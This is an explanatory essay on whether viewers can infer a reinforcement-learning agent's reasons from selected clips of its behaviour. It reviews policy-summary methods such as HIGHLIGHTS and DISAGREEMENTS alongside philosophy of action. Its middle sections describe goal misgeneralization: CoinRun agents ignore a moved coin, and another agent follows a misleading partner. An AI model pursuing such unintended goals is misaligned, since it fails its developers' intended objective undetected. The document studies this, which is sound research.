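# Can people tell why an agent acted from selected examples of its behaviour?

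## Explaining an agent by showing what it did

A policy summary is a small set of examples of an artificial agent's behaviour, chosen to give people an idea of how the agent behaves in general. The examples are usually short video clips. Researchers have tried the method mostly on programs that play simple games or drive simulated cars. The clips come without commentary, so viewers have to work out from the behaviour why the agent acted as it did.

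Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether people could tell what computer players of the arcade game Ms. Pacman cared about. Pacman moves through a maze and eats "normal pills" for a few points each and "power pills" for somewhat more. For a short while after he eats a power pill, the ghosts turn blue and he can eat them for a much larger score. At any other time, he loses a life if a ghost catches him. Some of the participants watched a video of five short scenarios, all from the same computer player. They described the player's strategy in their own words and then answered which "component do you think the Pacman cares about more", normal pills or power pills, with "both the same" as a third option. A second question compared power pills with blue ghosts. Participants earned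 a bonus of 30 cents for each player whose preferences they identified correctly. The instructions included an example in which Pacman heads straight for a power pill and then goes back. In the caption, the researchers interpreted this as a sign that he is interested in the power pill, and anyone watching such clips has to make the same kind of inference from where Pacman goes to what he is after.

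### How a learned agent picks its actions

In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses a series of actions in some environment, such as a game player, a robot or a language model that uses tools. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), a review of more than 250 papers, gives the standard definitions of the other basic terms. A state is the situation at one moment, such as the positions of Pacman, the ghosts and the remaining pills. An action is one of the moves available in that state. The policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, and it may specify a single action or give each action a probability. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns its policy by trial and error. It receives a number, the reward, after each action, and training pushes the policy towards the largest total reward. The reward function determines the reward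 for each action in each state.

A good move often pays off only later, so many agents also learn Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward to expect if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

Here, s is the state, a is the action, R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

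Septon's Pacman players received a reward of 1 for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill, 20 for the first blue ghost and −10 for dying. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, Pacman is at a junction, and only the next three steps matter. Going left earns a normal pill at each step, so its Q-value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Going right earns nothing at the first step, a power pill at the second and a blue ghost at the third, so its Q-value is 0 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 20 = 20.7. A player that takes the action with the highest Q-value turns right.

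Septon and colleagues created players with different priorities by multiplying these rewards by different weights. The first player weighted every reward by 1. The second weighted power pills by 1 and everything else by 0.01. The third weighted blue ghosts by 10, both kinds of pill by 0.1 and dying by 0.01. All three would turn right at the imaginary junction, and a clip of the turn would look the same for each, even though nearly all of the turn's value comes from the power pill for the second player and from the ghost for the third.

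The rewards alone don't show what a player prioritises. The player with equal weights concentrated on normal pills, even though they carry the lowest reward, because the maze holds so many of them. Septon and colleagues therefore examined each player's Q-values and actions over several full games before deciding which answers to count as correct.

### Why developers show clips

A developer can't explain how such a player behaves just by showing people its policy. The Pacman policies were neural networks that passed the pixels of the screen through several layers of learned numbers, and nobody can read a strategy off those numbers. Listing what the agent does in every state doesn't work either. In *Agent Strategy Summarization*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018) gave the example of a self-driving car, whose states combine speed, weather, road conditions, distances and the readings of cameras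 and radars. Even an experienced driver will never have thought about many of these states, such as one in which a tyre of the car in front explodes. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020) noted that delayed rewards add to the difficulty, because what an agent does now may depend on something that comes much later.

The remaining option is to watch the agent at work. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, considered this the trivial solution and explained that it fails because much of what an agent does is dull, as when a self-driving car sits in traffic for an hour. People who have to watch long recordings give up or stop paying attention, perhaps just before an important moment. Amir and Amir compared their alternative to the highlight videos that sports scouts make to show what a player can do, except that they wanted to include failures,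 which scouts tend to leave out.

They define a summary as a set T = ⟨t₁, …, t_k⟩ chosen from recordings of the agent, where each t is a run of l consecutive states together with the actions the agent took in them. The number k limits the time and effort required of the viewer. They preferred runs to single states because an action is hard to interpret without its context, and a viewer learns almost nothing from one second of a self-driving car's behaviour. In their experiment with Pacman, k was 5 and l was 40, so a viewer saw 200 states, which the algorithm had picked from 50 simulated games.

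### What the viewer gets, and what stays hidden

By this definition, a summary consists of situations and actions. It contains no reward function and no Q-values, and the viewer can't see which action the agent ranked second or how close the choice was. Amir and Amir also removed the game score from the screen so that participants would judge the play.

Clips also don't show what the agent expected to happen. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) trained an agent on Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river, and noticed that it sometimes hopped backwards for no reason they could see. A clip shows the hop and the cars around it, but it would look the same whether the agent had learned to expect a collision ahead or its value estimates were poor in that spot.

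A viewer of five clips can't directly tell whether the agent always behaves this way or did so only five times in 50 games. Amir and Amir found that participants' confidence did not reliably reflect how well they judged the agents, and suspected that participants thought a short summary was enough because they didn't know what it left out.

Other methods state a reason in words, rules or numbers. MYCIN, a medical advice program of the 1970s, let users ask "why" and showed them the rules that had led to its conclusion. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) uses a medical case to distinguish explanations from summaries. An explanation might give an agent's reasons for prescribing a drug to a particular patient, while a summary would show several patients and the treatment the agent would assign to each. In the Pacman study, Septon and colleagues gave some participants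 still pictures, each with a bar chart that split the Q-value of the chosen action into its sources. At the imaginary junction, the chart would have a bar of 4.5 for the power pill and one of 16.2 for the ghost, before any weighting. The viewer would not have to guess which counted for more in that state.

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, cite a social-science definition under which an explanation is causal and answers a why-question, and they describe their own policy summaries as "non-causal". By that definition, a summary is at most evidence from which a viewer might construct an explanation. Saulières nevertheless counts summaries among the four main ways of explaining a policy. The other three are building a policy that people can read, making the description of the agent's environment readable, and providing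 tools for inspecting the policy visually.

### Who picks the clips

Viewers can reason only from the clips they see, so it matters who chose them. A developer or an algorithm chooses pre-selected examples before the viewer sees anything. HIGHLIGHTS, for example, uses the agent's own Q-values to find the states where the choice of action matters most. Viewer-selected examples are ones the viewer finds by browsing or querying a record of behaviour. With ASQ-IT, built by Amitai and colleagues, a viewer can ask for clips in which a simulated car starts in lane 1 and ends in lane 4, watch the results, and then narrow the request to cases in which the car stays behind another vehicle throughout. The viewer's choice is still limited, because the system searches a library of existing recordings and a domain expert has chosen the terms on the menus.

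"Self-selected examples" can mean either clips chosen using the agent's own value estimates or clips that viewers choose for themselves. The terms "pre-selected" and "viewer-selected" avoid this confusion. An agent with poor value estimates may rank the wrong moments as important, as Amir and Amir themselves noted, while a viewer with a theory about the agent may look only at moments that seem relevant to that theory.

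### From describing behaviour to inferring intent

In 2018, Amir and colleagues proposed summarising an agent's behaviour to tell people in advance what it was likely to do, so that they could choose between agents, work alongside one or decide how much autonomy to grant it. They contrasted this with conveying the model by which the agent makes its decisions. They left open whether a summary should be visual or textual, and envisaged choosing some states through the agent's own reasoning and exploring others through the user's queries. In the 2019 journal version, they defined "agent" as any system whose strategy someone can formally capture or simulate, which includes much more than game-playing agents.

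Almost from the start, some researchers hoped that examples would reveal an agent's goals. The 2019 article by Amir and colleagues discusses a method by Sandy Huang and co-workers, who selected stretches of behaviour from which viewers were supposed to infer the agent's objectives. Lage and colleagues then pointed out that some viewers may work back to a goal, while others may just look for the most similar example and assume that the agent will do the same again. Later, Huber and colleagues combined summaries with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the picture that influenced a decision, and Septon and colleagues added their bar charts. By then, researchers were openly asking participants about the agent's priorities, which is much more than the 2018 proposal had promised to convey.

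Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) complained in *From Actions to Words* that methods built on curated demonstrations leave users "to infer intent from raw observations". They proposed that a language model should write the summary instead. One of them, Ofra Amir of the Technion in Haifa, also co-wrote the original proposal and HIGHLIGHTS, so the criticism came from within the field. She is a co-author of the Huber, Lage, Septon and ASQ-IT papers too, so much of the evidence on policy summaries comes from one circle of collaborators.

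Admoni and colleagues object to the work viewers must do to interpret clips, but a prior question is whether that work can succeed. An agent's reason here means the goal, priority or belief that led it to act, as opposed to a pattern that merely fits its actions. A participant who watches five clips and answers "power pills" may be right about the player without having good grounds, since the same clips might fit a player hunting ghosts just as well. For the inference to be valid, the conclusion must be true of the agent and the clips must support it. Can a handful of selected examples ever meet both conditions, and do the people who watch them draw valid inferences from them?

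## What it means to get an agent's reason right

In 1963 the philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out that a person can have a reason for an act, perform the act, and still not have done it for that reason. Suppose a man visits his aunt, whom he is fond of and whose house he hopes to inherit. Either is a reason to visit, but he may have gone only because of the house. Someone who watched him arrive could list both reasons correctly and still not know why he came.

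Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, divides Davidson's account into two claims. The first is that an agent's reason consists of a favourable attitude, such as a desire, towards some kind of action and a belief that this action is of that kind. The second is that the attitude and the belief cause the action. Without the second claim, a reason would only have to make the act look sensible, and nothing would distinguish the man's fondness from his hopes for the house. Davidson saw no good way to explain the "because" in "he went because he wanted the house" except as a cause. His account also separates what people do on purpose from what merely results. A man who flips a switch to light a room may also alert a burglar without wanting to or knowing that he would. Similarly, one turn by Pacman may reach a pill and avoid a ghost when only one of these mattered to the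 player.

Many of Davidson's contemporaries thought that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, his article did most to overturn that consensus, though some philosophers still reject the causal view. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, concedes that several of them have met Davidson's challenge without appealing to causes. He instead defends the causal view by arguing that people often do what they have reason to do, which would be an enormous coincidence if their reasons had no influence on them. So both camps accept that a reason someone acted on differs from one they merely had, but they disagree about what makes the difference.

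Causation isn't quite enough either. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows he could do this by letting go. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens, though he never chose to let go. To be the agent's reason, a desire and belief have to cause the action "in the right way", and philosophers have found it hard to say what that way is.

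### How people explain behaviour

The psychologist Bertram Malle has studied which explanations people give for behaviour. In *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, Malle, Knobe and Nelson (2007) define reasons as the contents of an agent's mental states, mainly beliefs and desires, in light of which and on the grounds of which the agent formed an intention to act. For example, "Anne studied for the test all night because she wanted to do well" gives Anne's reason, since she chose to study with that aim. "Anne was nervous about the test results because she wanted to do well" gives only a cause, since she did not choose to be nervous in order to do well.

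A reason explanation assumes that the agent was aware of the reason and that the reason made the action rational. It makes no sense to say that Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped her paint her room if she didn't know that he had helped. As an example of rationality, if someone wants to get in better shape and believes that running will achieve this, an intention to run follows rationally.

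People also explain intentional acts by what led to the agent's reasons, which Malle and colleagues call the causal history of reasons. Someone may say that Kim didn't vote because she is lazy, or because her whole family is apolitical. Neither statement implies that Kim thought "I am lazy, therefore I shouldn't vote". Her reason may have been that she trusted none of the candidates. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of relevant social science, Miller (2018) describes another type of explanation from Malle's work, the enabling factor, which explains how an intended act succeeded rather than why anyone attempted it.

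Miller cautions that this everyday psychology describes "how we think we think", which may not be how behaviour comes about. People apply it freely. In 1944, Heider and Simmel showed participants an animation of two triangles and a circle moving around, and the participants described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. People seem to want the same kind of account from machines. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), most of the human-like explanations that participants expected from a robot referred to what it perceived, wanted or thought. So if a viewer readily names a goal after watching Pacman, that is not evidence that Pacman has one.

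### What viewers add to an incomplete explanation

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, adapted Malle's scheme to AI systems. In their example, a self-driving car misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h because there was debris on its camera. It drove at 50, hit a bump it could not detect, left the road and hit a wall. The car's reading of the sign is an *internal representation*. The sign, the camera and the debris are *representation causes*, because the reading would have been different if they had been different. The bump is an *external cause*, because it contributed to the crash without affecting what the car represented. People understand each of these against a *contrast case*, such as the same drive with a clean camera.

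Jacovi and colleagues argue that when an explanation omits one of these parts, the person receiving it may guess the missing part and get it wrong. One of their examples is a program that sorts pictures of animals into carnivores and non-carnivores. It labels a cat a carnivore, and the explanation is a picture of a tiger from its training data. A viewer may conclude that the program relies on something the cat and the tiger share, perhaps the stripes or the family they belong to. If the program instead labels a lion a non-carnivore and the explanation is the same tiger, the viewer may look for a difference between the two animals. The viewer has to make these assumptions because the picture doesn't show what the program represented about the tiger.

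Clips of behaviour also don't show how the agent interpreted its surroundings. A viewer of five clips will naturally look for what the clips have in common, but Jacovi and colleagues warn that similarities between examples may play no part in the system's behaviour. People tend to fill in the missing reasoning with what they themselves might have been thinking. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study by Upol Ehsan and co-workers in which even computer-science students studying AI attributed human-like mental powers to an AI system after reading its explanations.

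### The agent that ran past the coin

To tell whether a viewer has guessed an agent's reason wrongly, we need to know what the reason was. This is hard to determine for a trained program, as a well-known experiment with a simple video game called CoinRun shows. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game. A character starts at the far left of a level, has to get past obstacles that kill it on contact, and collects a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward.

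Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where a coin worth 10 points always lay next to the wall at the right-hand end. The agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently.

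*CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, reports that such an agent still collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. This is weak evidence that the agent preferred coins, because a baseline agent collected the coin in 55.50% of levels, and an agent can run into a coin simply because it lies on the way. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and lava and from getting stuck less often.

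Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found something similar in a three-dimensional world where an agent earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a partner that knew the order went ahead, and the agent learned to follow that partner. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that always took a wrong order, the agent followed the new partner too and repeatedly lost points, even though it could observe its losses.

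### Reward and priorities

The reward function is the obvious candidate for an agent's reason. The developers have written it down exactly, so a researcher can mark a viewer's guess right or wrong, and training pushes the policy towards behaviour that gets the most reward.

CoinRun shows that an agent's reason isn't always its training reward. The agents had never been rewarded for reaching the end of a level without the coin, but they went there anyway. The training reward helps explain how the agent came to act as it does, but it isn't what the agent acts for. In Malle's terms, it is part of the causal history of the agent's reason, just as an apolitical family is part of the causal history of Kim's.

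A better version of this answer replaces the training reward with the priorities the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues call the reward that an agent appears to optimise its "behavioral objective", as opposed to the "intended objective" of its developers. Such priorities can be a matter of degree. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. It could pick up shields for protection, but earned no reward for them. Its training games lasted only 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In games of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone and neglected the apples, though not completely. A viewer who had to choose between "it wants apples" and "it wants shields" would have had no fully correct option. But a behavioural objective is itself an interpretation of behaviour, so we still need to know what makes that interpretation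 true.

### Beliefs and desires

For some agents, beliefs and desires are enough to identify the reason for an action. *Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2022) deals with programs whose developers explicitly write in goals, beliefs and preferences. In its example, Jo, an academic visiting colleagues, needs coffee. The kitchen has bad coffee and requires a staff card. Ann's office has good coffee, if Ann is in. The shop has very good coffee, which costs money. A "goal tree" lists these options with their conditions and steps, and the program chooses among the available options according to Jo's preferences. If Jo goes to the shop, the explanation is drawn from the same tree and says that he had money, Ann was out, and he prefers shop coffee to kitchen coffee. This meets Davidson's demand because the explanation gives the beliefs and preferences that produced the choice.

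A neural network that learned CoinRun from pixels contains no goal tree. One can still describe it in terms of beliefs and desires, but more than one description fits. It may want to reach the end of the level, or it may want the coin, as its developers intended, and falsely believe that coins are always at the end. The second description is strained when the coin is in plain view halfway along, but an interpreter could keep it by adding that the agent doesn't recognise the coin there. The clips alone don't determine how much of the behaviour to attribute to belief and how much to desire.

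People's preference for explanations of this kind doesn't show that the explanations are right either. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, asked participants about an imaginary phone assistant that unexpectedly buys its owner a bus ticket. The participants preferred explanations that included what the assistant valued, such as the shortest journey. They rated how believable, acceptable and comprehensible each explanation was, but none of those ratings depends on whether the explanation is true.

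*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes looking for beliefs and desires in the workings of AI systems as well as in their behaviour. The aim is a system that logs all of an AI's most relevant attitudes over time. With such a log for the CoinRun agent, one could look up whether it wanted the coin.

### The representation that caused the action

One could also leave out belief and desire and say that the reason is whatever internal representation led the agent to act. For a learned system, this answer is the closest to Davidson's "because". It allows two agents to behave identically for different reasons, as the man with the aunt might have done. Researchers can also test a proposed reason by changing the representation and checking whether the action changes.

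Langosco and colleagues gathered some evidence about why their CoinRun agent acted as it did. The agent had an "actor" that picked the moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward lay ahead and guided the actor's training. The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. This counts against the idea that the agent wanted the coin and was mistaken about where to find it.

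They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, where the coin usually lay during training. If the actor had been seeking that spot, it would have stopped there. Instead, all 114 times it reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, so there is no single answer to what "the agent" represented. Since the actor chooses the moves, its tendency is the better candidate for the agent's reason. But the researchers had to infer that tendency from what the agent did, just as a viewer would.

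An agent may also have nothing inside it that corresponds to a reason people would recognise. Jacovi and colleagues note that many AI systems, neural networks in particular, have no symbolic representations to translate into words. Even when researchers find a representation of something, such as whiskers in a picture of a cat, the system may not use it in its decision.

### The pattern an interpreter finds

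The philosopher Daniel Dennett questioned whether there has to be anything inside an agent to find. In *True Believers*, he contrasts two views of belief. On one, having a particular belief is like having a particular virus, an internal fact that an observer can only guess at. On the other, it is more like having style or talent, which depends on interpretation. His own position combines elements of both. As the forum essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* explains, he holds that behaviour contains objective patterns that correspond to beliefs and desires, and that these predict it unusually well for how simple they are. *Real Patterns* compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are mathematical points that help in calculating how a body will move but are not physical parts of it.

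This approach suits trained networks, and researchers have adopted it. Shah and colleagues, drawing on Dennett, define an agent's behaviour as consistent with a goal if one can view the agent as performing the corresponding task well. Under their definition, the agent need not represent the goal internally or "desire" to pursue it.

Langosco and colleagues used a mathematical version that they took from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and co-workers. It compares two hypotheses about a recorded run τ. Either an "agent" pursuing some reward function R produced the run, or a "device" d did, meaning a rule that pursues nothing:

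p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here, η(R) and η(d) are how plausible each reward function or device was beforehand, and p(τ | R) is the probability of the run if the agent were pursuing R. If the first sum is larger, the run counts as goal-directed. Langosco and colleagues tried this in a small grid. One policy had learned to reach a particular square, and it kept going there after they moved the target. It had a goal, although the wrong one, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent. Another policy had memorised a single route and moved at random elsewhere. It had essentially no goal, and its probability of being an agent was 0.07. Langosco and colleagues admit that the calculation quickly becomes intractable for large environments and that it is hard to choose sensible values for η.

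The usual objection to Dennett is that his test attributes beliefs and desires to too many things. A thermostat passes, for example, because it behaves as though it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes that it is colder. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes that attributing beliefs and desires is legitimate only when it connects episodes that would otherwise seem unrelated. Davidson's problem also returns. If the man's affection and his greed both predict every visit he has made so far, an interpreter who looks only at those visits can't tell which one motivated him.

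A defender of Dennett can reply that the pattern has to cover what the man would do in other circumstances, for example if his aunt sold the house. The different accounts then come close to agreeing in practice, because anyone who names a reason, whether it is a desire, an internal representation or a pattern, makes a claim about what would happen if things were different. Miller reports an old test of this kind from Heider. Romeo would climb a wall to reach Juliet, but iron filings drawn to a magnet would stop at the wall. In CoinRun, the test is to move the coin. An agent's reason, then, has to be a goal, priority or belief without which the agent would have acted differently. This requirement is looser than Davidson's, as it doesn't exclude the unnerved climber, but it is enough to rule out some answers about a game-playing agent.

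### Prediction, ability and recognition

A viewer who can predict an agent's next move doesn't necessarily know its reason. Someone who believes that the CoinRun agent wants the coin will predict its route correctly on every level where the coin lies at the end, and the mistake will show only when somebody moves the coin. A viewer may also know that the agent is heading for the end without knowing whether it will jump over the next enemy or wait for it to pass. Viewers who predict by similarity, as Lage and colleagues described, don't need any notion of a goal.

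An agent's ability is also separate from its goal. Langosco and colleagues compare an agent's capabilities to its understanding of how the environment works, and its goals to its reward function. Shah and colleagues produced failures of both kinds in the agent that followed its partner. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they gave it a misleading partner, it navigated as skilfully as before, but to the wrong places. It lost more points with the misleading partner, so a low score alone doesn't show whether an agent is incompetent or is capable but has a different goal. A viewer can tell which of two players is better by noticing which one dies more often, without knowing what either is trying to do.

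People may also recognise an agent by its mannerisms. If one CoinRun player hops at every step and another runs smoothly, a viewer could match new clips to the right player and still be wrong about both players' goals. Two players with different goals may also be impossible to tell apart on ordinary levels. The 2023 paper includes an agent trained with a different method, which kept learning on levels where the coin had been moved but received no reward information there. This agent went back for the coin when the standard agent stayed stuck at the end of the level. If the coin had been in its usual place, neither agent would have had a reason to go back, and a viewer would not have seen this difference.

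### When an inference is valid

Suppose a viewer watches five clips in which the agent runs to the end of a level and picks up the coin there, and she concludes that it wanted to reach the end. Her conclusion is correct, but only by luck. The clips don't support it, because an agent that wanted the coin would have done the same. A second viewer who concludes from the same clips that the agent wanted the coin is wrong, although his reasoning is no worse than hers.

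Probability theory gives a way to measure support. To compare "it wants the coin" with "it wants to reach the end", one multiplies the odds before watching by how much more probable the clip is under one hypothesis than under the other:

P(coin | clip) / P(end | clip) = [P(clip | coin) / P(clip | end)] × [P(coin) / P(end)]

When the coin lies at the end, both hypotheses make the clip equally probable. The fraction in square brackets equals 1, so the odds don't change, however many such clips the viewer sees. Suppose instead that the coin has moved, and that an agent that wants it gets it on 95% of levels, while an agent heading for the end runs into it on 55%, about as often as the baseline agent in the 2023 paper. A clip in which the agent collects the coin favours "coin" by 0.95 to 0.55, or about 1.7 to 1, while a clip in which it misses the coin favours "end" by 0.45 to 0.05, or 9 to 1.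 After one miss, a viewer who started with even odds should be 90% confident that the agent isn't after the coin, provided that nobody picked the clip because of how it ended.

Even then, the evidence supports only part of what the viewer might say. "It wants to reach the end" could mean that the agent is heading for the wall or that it is moving right, and running past the coin is consistent with both. Langosco and colleagues needed the permeable wall to tell them apart. Before that experiment, a viewer could validly conclude only that the coin wasn't the agent's goal.

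Jacovi and colleagues use a different standard, counting an explanation as successful if it leaves the viewer with a "coherent" understanding, meaning that a reasonable search turns up no further observations that contradict it. They don't require it to be correct, since there is usually no way to establish what a system's reasoning was. By this standard, a viewer who thinks the agent wants the coin has a successful explanation for as long as the coin stays at the end of the level. That may be enough for someone who will only ever see the agent on such levels, but not for someone who wants to know what will happen when conditions change.

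A viewer's confidence can be wrong whether or not her answer is right. The five clips should not have made the first viewer any surer of her answer, and if she was certain, she was overconfident despite being right. A viewer who has seen the agent run past several coins and still thinks the explanations are equally likely is underconfident. A questionnaire that records only people's answers will detect neither error, and it will give the first viewer's lucky guess full marks.

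## How the examples are chosen, and by whom

A viewer learns far more about the CoinRun agent's goal from a clip of it running past a coin than from any number of clips in which it collects one at the end of a level, so the choice of clips matters. Researchers have devised many rules for picking clips, but they designed only some of them to convey an agent's goals. Most of the others are meant to show how an agent usually behaves or how good it is at its task.

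### Typical behaviour

The simplest rule is to pick clips at random. As a baseline for HIGHLIGHTS, Amir and Amir drew five stretches of play from the recordings, each with the same chance of being picked, so situations that Pacman met often were more likely to appear. Septon and colleagues used a similar baseline, which showed participants states that the agent encountered often.

Random clips give viewers a good idea of how common a behaviour is, but they often miss what an agent does in rare situations. If Pacman flees from ghosts in 30% of all stretches, on average 30% of the clips will show him fleeing. But if only 1 CoinRun level in 100 has its coin somewhere other than the end, five random clips have about a 5% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of including such a level, so most viewers would never see the situation that separates the two possible goals. If a developer instead shows only the five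 most common situations, viewers will see none of the rare ones.

### Moments when a lot depends on the choice

HIGHLIGHTS picks the moments when a wrong move would cost the agent most. Amir and Amir explain the idea with an example from driving. Choosing between two turns in a city matters little if the arrival time is about the same either way, but missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay. They define the importance of a state s as the gap between the Q-values of the best and the worst action available there:

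I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

In Pacman, important states include those where a ghost is very close and those where Pacman has a chance to eat a power pill or a ghost.

The algorithm goes through the agent's games step by step, computing I(s) at each step and keeping a list of at most five states. While the list has room, it adds the current state. Once the list is full, a new state replaces the least important one only if it is more important. The algorithm saves each state with the 29 states before it and the 10 after it, so that viewers can see how the situation arose and what happened next. After adding a state, it skips the next 50 so that clips don't overlap, which means it can miss an even more important moment shortly afterwards. The five clips that remain after 50 games form the summary.

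The five most important moments may all be much alike, such as five narrow escapes from a ghost. Amir and Amir therefore wrote a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which compares each new state with the most similar state on the list instead of the least important one. If the new state is more important, it replaces the similar one. The algorithm then compares escapes mainly with other escapes, so a clip of Pacman eating a power pill can stay on the list even if every escape scores higher.

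Amir and Amir also admitted a weakness in their formula. An agent with many possible actions would never consider the worst of them, so a comparison with the worst action may mean little. Huber and colleagues later compared the best action with the second best:

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − second-highest Q(s, a)

The two formulas can rank the same situations in opposite orders. Suppose Pacman has three moves at each of two junctions, with Q-values of 10, 9 and 1 at the northern junction and 10, 5 and 4 at the southern one. Best minus worst gives 9 for the northern junction and 6 for the southern one, so it ranks the northern junction higher. Best minus second best gives 1 for the northern junction and 5 for the southern one, which reverses the ranking. At the northern junction, two moves are almost equally good and the third is much worse, perhaps because it leads into a ghost. A clip would show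 Pacman avoiding the bad move, as most competent players would. At the southern junction, one move is clearly better than the others, so a clip is more likely to show something that this particular player values.

Septon and colleagues defined importance in two ways in the same paper. For a simulated car, they used the value of the best action minus that of the worst, and for Pacman, the value of the best action minus that of the second best. They reasoned that importance depends on which actions an environment offers.

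Both formulas measure how much value is at stake, regardless of its source. In the earlier imaginary junction, three normal pills lie to the left and a power pill followed by a blue ghost lies to the right. The gap in value between the two moves is about 4.6 for the player that prefers power pills and about 162 for the player that prefers ghosts. Each gap is large by that player's standards, so HIGHLIGHTS could well pick the same turn for both summaries. Neither formula gives extra weight to moments that would distinguish one set of priorities from another.

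Amir and Amir never claimed that it did. They wanted to help people judge what an agent can and can't do, for example when choosing one to play on their behalf. Others have since used the algorithm to produce general-purpose summaries, and Admoni and colleagues compared its summaries with those their language model wrote.

Amir and Amir suggested combining the importance values of several agents when an agent's own value estimates are poor. Amir and colleagues proposed drawing on people's judgement instead. Volunteers would each receive an agent that is complete except for its strategy, and would program the strategy they would use. Situations that many of these programs treat as special cases are probably ones that people think matter. Clips of those situations would show how the agent being explained handles what people consider important, which may differ from what its own value estimates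 rank as important.

### Several kinds of interesting moment

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, thought importance was too narrow a criterion and added several others. Their program calculates these from the agent's value estimates and from records the agent can keep as it learns, such as how often it visited each state and what it did there.

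Their frequency measure finds the agent's most and least common situations. Rare ones may be places that the agent hardly explored, or places that it learned to avoid after something bad happened there. A second measure, certainty, finds states in which the agent nearly always does the same thing and states in which its choices vary. It uses the formula

ξ = −Σₓ p(x) ln p(x) / ln N

where p(x) is the share of visits on which the agent took action x and N is the number of actions available. A frog in Frogger has four moves. If it always makes the same move in some state, ξ is 0. If it divides its visits equally between two moves, ξ is 0.5, and if it uses all four equally often, ξ is 1. The records may cover the training period, in which case a high value can mean that the agent found the state hard to learn, even if it no longer hesitates there.

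The program also looks for local maxima and minima in value. A state is a local maximum if the agent values it at least as highly as every state it has seen follow it, and a local minimum if the agent values it no more highly than any of those states. The last measure finds the most likely route from a minimum to a maximum. A clip of this route shows the agent getting out of difficulty and reaching something it values.

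Local maxima come closest to revealing goals. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that they may show an agent's "acquired preferences", and compare the end point of a route to the agent's reason and the likelihood of the route to its beliefs. But in CoinRun, a clip that stopped in front of the wall, where the critic's estimates peaked, would have suggested a goal that the agent didn't act on. This mismatch is less of a risk with the frogs, which chose their moves by the same Q-values that determined the maxima. Even so, a maximum may be only an intermediate state. Sequeira and Gervasio give the example of the game Asteroids, where destroying an asteroid is a local maximum until new asteroids appear.

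The measures were meant mainly to convey agents' capabilities and limitations, which is very different from conveying their reasons, as the frogs illustrate. One frog had vision that was badly calibrated for the task. Another lost 10,000 points for dying in the river, where the others lost 200. In 2,000 test games, the frog with poor vision lost 3,027 lives by running out of moves, and the frog with the larger penalty lost 2,396 in the same way. A clip of a frog running out of moves shows a limitation, but it could come from either frog.

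### Disagreements between two agents

Separate summaries may be of little use to someone choosing between two agents. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, pointed out that two good agents are likely to rate the same moments as important and to act alike in them. Their HIGHLIGHTS summaries will then look similar, even if the agents behave differently elsewhere. Amitai and Amir's DISAGREEMENTS algorithm searches for these differences.

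One agent, the Leader, plays the game. At every step, the algorithm checks what the other agent, the Disagreer, would do in the same state. Whenever the two differ, the Disagreer takes over for a few steps, 5 in Frogger and 10 on a simulated motorway. The algorithm records what happens, then returns to the point where they differed and continues the Leader's game. The agents then swap roles, because the Leader determines which parts of the game come up. Viewers see both agents on screen together.

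Many disagreements are trivial, such as whether to overtake on the left or on the right when both cars end up in the same place. The algorithm therefore ranks disagreements by how much their outcomes differ. It rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1 and rates the state in which each agent ends up by adding the two agents' valuations of it. The importance of a disagreement is the difference between these ratings:

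Im = |V(e_L) − V(e_D)|, with V(e) = V_L(e) + V_D(e)

Here, e_L and e_D are the states that the Leader and the Disagreer reach, and V_L and V_D are their respective valuations.

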